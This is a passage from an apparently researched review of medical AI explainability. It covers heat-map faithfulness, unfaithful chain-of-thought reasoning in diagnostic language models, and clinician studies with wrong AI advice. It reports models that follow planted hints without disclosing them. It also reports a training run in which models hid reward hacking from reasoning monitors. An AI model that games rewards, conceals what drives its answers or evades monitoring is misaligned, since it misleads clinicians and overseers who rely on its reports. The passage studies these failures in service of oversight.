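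Maps can also move closer to the radiologists' markings without becoming more faithful. Akter and colleagues trained a network to classify brain tumours on MRI scans and rewarded it for producing consistent Grad-CAM maps when they flipped or cropped the scan. The share of maps with their peak inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. On three tests that removed or restored parts of the scan, faithfulness improved on one, worsened on another and stayed the same on the third. For pituitary tumours, both versions of the network were over 94% accurate, yet fewer than 13% of the peaks fell inside the tumour. Earlier work had shown that models can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other parts of the scan, so maps that peak outside the tumour may correctly show what the network used.

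Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 models with 7 million to 303 million parameters, using two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. In most comparisons, the larger models' heat maps matched the marked areas no better than the smaller models' did.

### What the model saw there

A heat map can highlight the correct area without showing what the model responded to there. Colour over the right lung could come from haze, a drain lying across the lung, or the sharpness of that part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone could help separate chest X-rays with and without COVID-19 in a public dataset. A model that relied on the sharpness of the lungs could therefore produce a map that radiologists would approve.

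If wrong diagnoses came with odd-looking maps, doctors could at least use the maps as a warning. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on films from the NIH, where their training data came from, and on films from Stanford and Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether a film showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of its flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so there were plenty of errors to detect. For each map, the researchers calculated:

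enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

A map with 75% of its heat inside a chest that fills half the image has an enrichment of 1.5. The convolutional network's median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for correct and wrong flags alike. The researchers then measured how well enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones, and compared it with the model's own margin, meaning how far its score was above the threshold. These are the AUCs for the convolutional network:

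| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the heat map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin above the threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

At two sites the maps were no better than guessing. In Hanoi they were somewhat useful, but less so than the margin. Of the network's flags there, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by enrichment slightly increased the share that were false. Trusting chest-centred maps because they helped in Hanoi would therefore have misled clinicians at the NIH. The results may differ because the models flagged a different mix of findings at each site.

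This is strong evidence against one automatic check, but enrichment is a crude measure because it counts heat on the wrong lung as a success. A radiologist would notice that error at once. No radiologists read the maps in this study, so it can't show how well they would do.

In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, maps for false alarms were just as concentrated on the chest as maps for correct detections. A confident false alarm usually means that the network found strong but misleading evidence for a disease in a sensible place. This undermines a common argument in papers that introduce new models. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), for example, applied seven methods to chest films that did show disease, and concluded from the maps that the model relies on relevant anatomy instead of peculiarities of the dataset.

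### Why that led to the diagnosis

The doctor with the 03:12 film wants to know why the system chose pneumonia over heart failure. A heat map is normally made for one diagnosis at a time, and the maps for the two diseases could highlight the same haze. Poolpol and colleagues note that maps made only from a transformer's attention are the same whichever diagnosis the doctor asks about.

A developer could get closer by computing the gradient of the pneumonia score minus the heart-failure score. The result would show which pixels favoured one disease over the other, but not which of their features mattered. The network might have responded to the haze's texture, its density or its presence on only one side. As with models A and B, a map with two bright patches also wouldn't show whether either patch alone was enough for a flag or both were necessary.

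For some networks, Chapagai and colleagues show that the map adds even less than it seems to. Their convolutional network averages its final grid and then applies a simple weighted sum. In such a network, if M is the map before the software removes its negative values:

sum of M over all cells = number of cells × (z − c)

Here z is the model's score before conversion to a probability, and c is a constant. The map therefore shows the same score spread over the film. A doctor who treats a score of 0.91 and strong heat on the map as separate evidence is counting some of the same evidence twice.

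Missed diagnoses are even harder to explain with heat maps. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports that when its baseline network confidently classified cancers as normal, Grad-CAM showed no relevant activity. An empty map is consistent with the network not responding to the tumour, but it does not explain why. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM shows where a model focuses and not why it makes a decision.

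### What developers can learn from many maps

Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current methods can justify decisions about individual patients. Saporta and colleagues likewise think heat maps are not reliable enough to validate an individual clinical decision, but they add that developers have used the maps successfully to build and understand models. A developer can look at hundreds of maps, notice a pattern and then run an experiment to see whether it is real.

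The best-known example concerns models that detected COVID-19 on chest films. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the design of several recent systems. Their films with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and those without it came from the NIH. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the film, the shoulders, and the letters that technicians place on a film to mark left and right. The style of those letters differed between the two sets of films.

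The researchers then swapped the letters between a film with COVID-19 and one without. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million on the healthy film (a rise of 13.85 in log odds) and divided them by about 280 on the other. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that changes this large were very unlikely to be due to chance. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film multiplied the odds by about 700.

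The heat maps alone would have been weak evidence, but they helped the researchers decide where to experiment. These models lost half their performance at new hospitals, but such tests can still miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model could use it and still pass the test. A pneumonia system that relies on whether the scanner was portable could pass in the same way.

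DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients. Their results support asking developers to search for shortcuts before release more than they support showing a heat map with every diagnosis, because a doctor on a night shift has no time to swap letters between films and rerun the model.

A developer who knows what to look for also has an advantage in reading heat maps. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model that learned to label any photograph with a white square in the corner as a car. When the square was present, gradient maps peaked on it 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100%. On photographs without the square, Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, and gradient maps did 56% of the time. Someone who had planted the square would understand why, but a user with one photograph would see only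 a blank corner highlighted.

Hospitals could also track heat maps over time to detect changes in their patients or equipment. Chapagai and colleagues found that the maps shifted between hospitals. At Stanford, though, the convolutional network's heat maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings, while the transformer's became more concentrated overall. A hospital might learn from a shift that something had changed, but not whether the diagnoses had become worse.

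At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked films with fluid in the lungs well above most others, but with the threshold from the NIH it flagged fewer than 1% of the films with fluid. The researchers think a hospital with a limited number of expertly labelled films should use them to reset the model's thresholds.

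## Do a language model's written reasons match what drove its answer?

A language model's written reasons come from the model itself, unlike heat maps and feature scores, and are much easier to read. Many models now write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) distinguishes the reasoning trace, which the model writes first, from the response, which the user reads. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a doctor who uses one of these models will usually see only the reasons in the response.

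### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) sets four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to count as a faithful explanation. Suppose a system concludes that the woman with the swollen calf has a pulmonary embolism. It writes that she had a knee operation ten days ago, that one calf is swollen and that it hurts to breathe in.

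- Causal relevance: each step has to matter to the answer. If the text could just as well have described a normal calf, the step about the calf fails.
- Causal dependence: the answer has to come from the stated steps. It doesn't if the model copied the diagnosis from an earlier doctor's note and then found reasons for it.
- Completeness: the text has to disclose every critical factor, though not every computation.
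- Soundness: the steps have to follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness. "The film came from a portable scanner, so this is pneumonia" is bad reasoning, but if the system reached its answer that way, a doctor would very much want to know. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, yet they also describe all four conditions, including soundness, as jointly necessary. The other three are close to what a substantive explanation needs.

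Barez and colleagues also counted how often researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. They collected 1,000 recent papers that mention chain of thought in their abstracts, the latest from June 2025, and had GPT-4o sort them by their claims. In 21.7% of the papers, the main method or a safety argument would fail if the chain of thought did not reflect the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers, which the researchers checked by hand. With so few medical papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to over half.

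A language model's written reasons are likely to differ from its computation, because the model does many things in parallel while its text can describe only one line of reasoning at a time. Using their attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

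### Removing one finding at a time

One way to test a stated reason is to delete the finding it cites and ask again. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons per question, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time. On average, this changed the answer for only 10% to 12% of the reasons.

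*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* used a similar test on 150 questions and six models, most of them fairly small. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

These results don't show that most of the stated reasons had no influence. In one question that Afolabi and colleagues used, a baby boy has repeated bacterial infections, pale skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large pockets of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. If someone blanked out the infections, a doctor could still make the diagnosis from the hair and the blood cells, even if the infections had played a part in her original judgement.

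Suppose a model simply adds up evidence. Its log odds of an embolism start at −2, and the operation, the swollen calf and the pain each add 2. It diagnoses an embolism whenever the probability is above 50%.

| Findings in the record | Log odds | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 12% |
| Any one | 0 | 50% |
| Any two | 2 | 88% |
| All three | 4 | 98% |

With all three findings, the model diagnoses an embolism. Removing any one of them leaves a probability of 88%, so the diagnosis stands. A test that removes one finding at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them mattered, when all three contributed equally. A written explanation listing all three would be a complete and accurate account of the evidence behind the diagnosis.

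The same test can give the opposite result. If the log odds had started at −5, the three findings would have raised them to 1, a probability of 73%. Removing any one finding would lower the probability to 27% and change the diagnosis, so all three reasons would pass. The findings have the same weights in both versions, and only the diagnosis's winning margin differs.

This may explain a result that *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* calls a paradox. Removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. The paper suggests that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. But correct answers may also have more supporting evidence than they need, so that removing one concept doesn't change them. Likewise, the models' reasons appeared more faithful on hard questions, where there is probably less surplus evidence.

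Barez and colleagues discuss a related kind of redundancy inside the model, where one route to an answer can take over when another is blocked. In their view, a step is not causally relevant if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. If a doctor had three good reasons for a diagnosis and would still reach it without any one of them, this standard would count none of the three as relevant.

Researchers could get a better answer by recording the model's probability instead of just its final choice. In the example above, the drop from 98% to 88% would show that each finding mattered. Researchers could also remove several findings together. If the model still diagnosed an embolism after all its stated reasons were removed from the record, that would be much stronger evidence against its explanation. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence,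 and both studies recommend testing combinations.

### How much chance could explain

Chance can distort these results in the other direction, because an answer that varies between runs may change after a deletion even if the deleted finding had no effect. The obvious control is to repeat the unchanged question and count how often the answer changes. Neither study reports doing this as part of its removal test.

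*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* includes enough information for a rough check. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked each model every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. If a model gives its most common answer in a fraction p of its runs, two runs will give different answers at least 1 − p of the time.

| Model | Answer changed after a removal | Minimum disagreement between two identical runs |
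|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 8% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |

If the removal tests used the same temperature, chance could explain nearly all of the changes in OpenBioLLM's answers and most of those in MiniMax's, but probably not most of those in DeepSeek-R1's or MedGemma's.

Chance may also explain a strange finding in the study by Afolabi and colleagues. Blanking out a quotation turned a wrong answer from ChatGPT-5 into a right one 31% of the time, but turned a right answer into a wrong one only 5% of the time. The researchers take this as likely evidence that the stated reasons were rationalisations. But ChatGPT-5 answered only eight questions wrongly, and a model's answers are more likely to change on questions it gets wrong. Asking again with the quotation left in might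 also have corrected some of those answers.

Because chance inflates the apparent influence of stated reasons and redundancy reduces it, neither 10% nor 23% is a good estimate of the proportion of reasons that mattered.

### Changing facts about the patient

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed facts as well as removing them. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Some edits changed the patient's age or sex, some reversed the severity of a condition, and some turned a finding into its opposite, so that "reports" became "does not report". The researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial models, so their main result covers the other 11. These are the outcomes for 10,615 edited questions:

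| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In 72.9% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. Chance is less of a problem here because the researchers made these models choose the most likely token every time. The figure also doesn't depend much on wording, since it was 74.3% when another language model judged whether the reasoning had used the new fact.

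One of the questions asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness, contradicting the new question, and gave the same answer as before.

But many of the edits gave the models no reason to change their answers. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither thought the edit had clearly made a different answer correct. The criticism therefore depends on the reasoning leaving out the new fact, which sometimes doesn't need to be mentioned. If a sprained wrist needs the same splint at 40 and at 75, a doctor can explain her choice without mentioning the patient's age. The 72.9% includes both omissions like this one and contradictions like Llama's.

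The more worrying cases are the 16.6% in which the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the new fact. Two models, Meditron-7B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, produced about half of them. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful. In one, a patient seemed to have sepsis, and the model switched to a non-urgent answer after the researchers changed the patient's demographic details. If the written reasons don't mention age or sex, a doctor can't learn from them that either affected the model's assessment of urgency.

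Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning. They cut it off halfway, deleted steps, altered numbers and swapped neighbouring steps, then let the model finish. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. But the original question was still there, so a model could have worked out the answer again. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers that cancel out.

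In another test, nine of the models did about as well answering directly as reasoning first. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. These models may not have needed written steps for exam questions. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a chain of thought is more likely to matter on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Diagnosing a patient with five illnesses and a long record may be such a problem, but multiple-choice questions can't show whether it is.

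Xu and colleagues call a chain of thought decorative if it does not drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative text doesn't have to misdescribe what drove the answer. Most of the models in their main result have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

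### Planting a wrong answer

Researchers can add something they know will influence the model, instead of removing evidence listed in its written reasons. If the answer changes, they know the cause and can check whether the written reasons mention it. Redundant evidence doesn't interfere with this test.

Afolabi and colleagues labelled a wrong option as correct in a line added to each question. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell from 87–91% to 13–26%, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

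ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51 of 100 cases, but chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether it mentioned the hint or not. When the hint was correct, Claude never mentioned it in 100 questions. The instructions asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room for detail, but a hint that could reverse the answer belonged in even a two-sentence explanation.

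An older version of this test gives a different result. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position afterward, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues tried the same idea on their newer models and found almost no effect. Weaknesses found in old models may therefore have disappeared from current ones, so each weakness has to be tested again.

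Patient records can mislead in ways similar to the sentence "the correct answer is B", though no doctor would write that in one. Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a diagnostic error that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. They tested three models on 8,627 medical questions, adding either a sentence that gave false clinical evidence for a wrong answer or one that only asserted that the wrong answer was right. They also asked every question without a misleading sentence, a control that the removal studies lack.

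| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The last two rows come from a subset of 1,153 questions. All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the false evidence but mentioned the assertion less often. This is unfortunate for doctors because an unsupported opinion in a record should count for less than a finding.

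An assertion attributed to a medical authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, while the same kind of assertion attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. A consultant's mistaken guess in the notes could therefore mislead the model more often than a patient's.

A doctor also can't rely on a response just because it doesn't mention anything suspicious. Between 61% and 88% of the responses that left out the assertion had followed it, while only 2% to 15% of those that left out the false evidence had followed that evidence.

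GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is the newest model in any of these medical studies. Companies have since released more capable models, which may behave differently. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 was harder to mislead than the two open models, but its responses left out the bare assertion more often than the small DeepSeek model's did. Written reasons may therefore not improve as much as accuracy does.

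### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, and one that omits the hint may still be accurate in what it includes.

Researchers tested three small models on general-knowledge and science questions. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful, because a hint had changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention the hint. The researchers then replaced each of those explanations with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting, 60%. The explanations had affected those answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

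Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a "Stanford professor", the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from the model Gemma would mention it was close to 90%. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention. They conclude that some omissions are due to chance and limited space, but they don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

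Linzmayer and Elhadad found medical evidence for part of this argument. They took 40 reasoning traces in which the small DeepSeek model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at various points, added the part before the cut to the original question, which lacked the misleading sentence, and let the model continue 30 times. If the trace had no influence on the answer, the model should have gone back to its usual answers.

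Instead, the model often reached the planted answer even though the misleading sentence had been removed, so the text of the trace must have carried the influence. To reach that answer at least half the time, it typically needed the first 35% of the trace if the sentence had given false evidence, and 72% if it had been a bare assertion. The later rise after an assertion may partly reflect a general tendency of models to settle on an answer late. The researchers had no matching traces from ordinary questions to check this.

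A written reason can help produce an answer without revealing why the model favoured that reason. Suppose a system writes that one-sided haze makes heart failure less likely, and this sentence does push it towards pneumonia. If it wrote the sentence only because an old note contained the word "pneumonia", the doctor would learn about one real influence on the diagnosis but miss the most important one, the note. She could not predict that deleting the note would change the diagnosis.

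Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation that omits the note may not be false. But it fails the completeness condition of Barez and colleagues, and it doesn't substantively explain why the system chose pneumonia over heart failure. Generating 16 explanations in the hope that one will mention the note isn't practical for a busy doctor, although a developer could do it before release.

### Reasoning traces and training

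Full traces reveal much more than responses do. In the experiments by Linzmayer and Elhadad, the two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of their traces. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 mini to look for decisions influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary decisions, it caught 46% of the misled decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 18% from any model's responses.

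Those figures rose to 78% and 32% with a description of the typical warning signs. The researchers had derived the description from the same data, so it might work less well on other data. A hospital that wants to audit a diagnostic system would still have good reason to ask for access to the traces.

However, the way a company trains its model can make the traces less useful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the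 reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that the penalty reached the reasoning by accident, and gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

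The tasks weren't medical, but the makers of diagnostic systems could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company's reviewers notice that a model's reasoning sometimes cites the use of a portable scanner as evidence of pneumonia. If the company penalises the model in training for mentioning scanners, the model may stop mentioning them but still rely on them. The reasoning would then look better to reviewers even though patients were getting the same wrong diagnoses. A regulator could ask whether the developer had trained on the text of the reasoning, because the answer affects how far reviewers can trust reasoning that shows no problems.

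Rewarding explanations that doctors like could have a similar effect. It would teach the model which reasons sound right to doctors, and those may not be the reasons that drive its answers.

### Claims that a doctor can check

A stated reason can be useful to a doctor even if nobody knows whether it drove the answer. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation doesn't describe what the model did, but it can help a doctor check the diagnosis.

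Written reasons can also reveal that a system has misread the case. A doctor who asked about chronic mountain sickness and got an explanation about the acute kind would know at once that something was wrong. A drug name alone would have given her less evidence of the mistake. GPT-5.4 repeated the false evidence in its response about half the time, and in those cases a doctor could have checked the record and seen that the finding wasn't there.

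A doctor can likewise check the statement about one-sided haze in the invented pneumonia explanation against the X-ray and a BNP test, regardless of what made the system suggest pneumonia.

The doctor should also look for what the explanation leaves out. If the system explains why the woman with the swollen calf has pneumonia and never mentions her knee operation, the doctor can't tell whether it overlooked the operation or gave it little weight. But she can weigh the operation herself, and she can add it to the question in plain words and ask again several times. If the answer changes to an embolism in most of the new runs but in few repeats of the original question, she has evidence that stating the operation plainly affects the system's answer, which the first explanation didn't show.

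## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong diagnoses?

Even when a doctor can check part of an explanation, she may not do so, or may miss the error. To find out how often explanations help, researchers have to test doctors. They show doctors some AI suggestions that the researchers know are wrong, with and without explanations, and count how many the doctors accept.

### Trust and the ability to tell right from wrong

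The most useful measure is how much more often clinicians follow right suggestions than wrong ones:

reliance gap = share of right suggestions followed − share of wrong suggestions followed

Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right, and clinicians follow 70% of all suggestions. After the developer adds an explanation, they follow 85% of both the right and the wrong suggestions. The last column shows a better explanation, which also makes clinicians reject more of the wrong suggestions.

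| | No explanation | Explanation that only raises trust | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong suggestions followed (of 20) | 14 | 17 | 8 |
| Reliance gap | 0 points | 0 points | 45 points |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 62 | 71 | 80 |

In the middle column, clinicians trust the system more but are no better at telling its correct suggestions from its wrong ones. They get more diagnoses right only because they defer more often to a system that is usually right, and they would get 80 right by accepting every suggestion. If the system were right only 40 times in 100, the same increase in trust would reduce their correct decisions from 46 to 43. The last row assumes a yes-or-no diagnosis, so that rejecting a wrong suggestion produces the right answer.

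A study that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether an explanation helps clinicians catch errors. To show that, a study has to include wrong AI suggestions and report separately how clinicians responded to them.

### Heat maps and marked images

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and in the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.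 About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Accuracy with the biased model was 2.3 percentage points higher when clinicians saw heat maps, whereas it should have fallen further if the maps had only raised trust. But chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a 7.2-point gain would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm from the biased model.

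The maps didn't help clinicians catch the model's errors, even though they showed what was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician could have concluded from such a map that the model was responding to the patient's age rather than the lungs. A faithful explanation can expose a shortcut only if the clinician notices the irrelevant feature and realises what it means.

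*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. The study gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, sometimes with marks on the image showing where the finding was. The marks improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

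But all the advice was correct, so the study could measure the equivalent of the rise from 56 to 68 in the example above, but not the rise from 14 to 17. A physician who accepted everything would have had a perfect score. The result still shows that a mark can help an emergency physician find something that a radiologist might have seen without it, but a mark in the wrong place might be just as convincing. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also tested only correct advice.

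Chanda, Hauser and colleagues found that explanations raised clinicians' confidence without clearly making them more accurate (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). Their system looks for specific signs of melanoma, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. In the experiment, 116 clinicians judged images of melanomas and harmless moles, first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with the signs it had found outlined on the image.

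| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy (average for melanomas and moles) | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the system when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. The changes in accuracy and in agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses were small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test, the system was right about 81% of the time. If it was equally accurate here, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82%, and the reliance gap shrank from about 17 points to 14. This rough estimate gives no sign that the explanations helped clinicians spot the system's mistakes.

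Other studies also found small effects on accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an experiment with 76 dermatologists, explanations raised accuracy by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

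Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), counted 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two. The count doesn't show whether clinicians in the five studies where performance improved caught more errors or just accepted more good advice.

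### Written reasons for wrong diagnoses

Written reasons might work better than heat maps because they contain claims that a doctor can check. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six invented cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations available to one randomly chosen group. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations.

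*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI and about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Even trained physicians who were free to ignore the advice were therefore vulnerable to its mistakes. But both groups received the same kind of text, so the trial doesn't show whether written reasons made the mistakes easier or harder to catch.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes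 in.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers counted correct and incorrect explanations separately.)

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

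The figures support this conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis, which gave almost no explanation. Part of the advantage of the step-by-step format arose because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. The format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with the step-by-step format, so the study provides little evidence about how doctors treat wrong reasoning in general.

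The ranked list did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and so discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. The cases also differed between formats. With the ranked list, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and some of those may have been hard enough that radiologists would have made the same mistake by themselves.

Researchers can rule out such coincidences by asking physicians for their own answer first and counting how often they change it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians and a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. For each question, physicians gave an answer, saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then gave a final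 answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The reliance gap here compares decisions in which only the system was right with decisions in which only the physician was right.

| | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source did | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for the system's right one | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) | 64% |
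| Gave up a right answer when the system was wrong | 65% (15 of 23) | 8% (2 of 25) | 35% |
| Reliance gap | 12 points | 26 points | 29 points |

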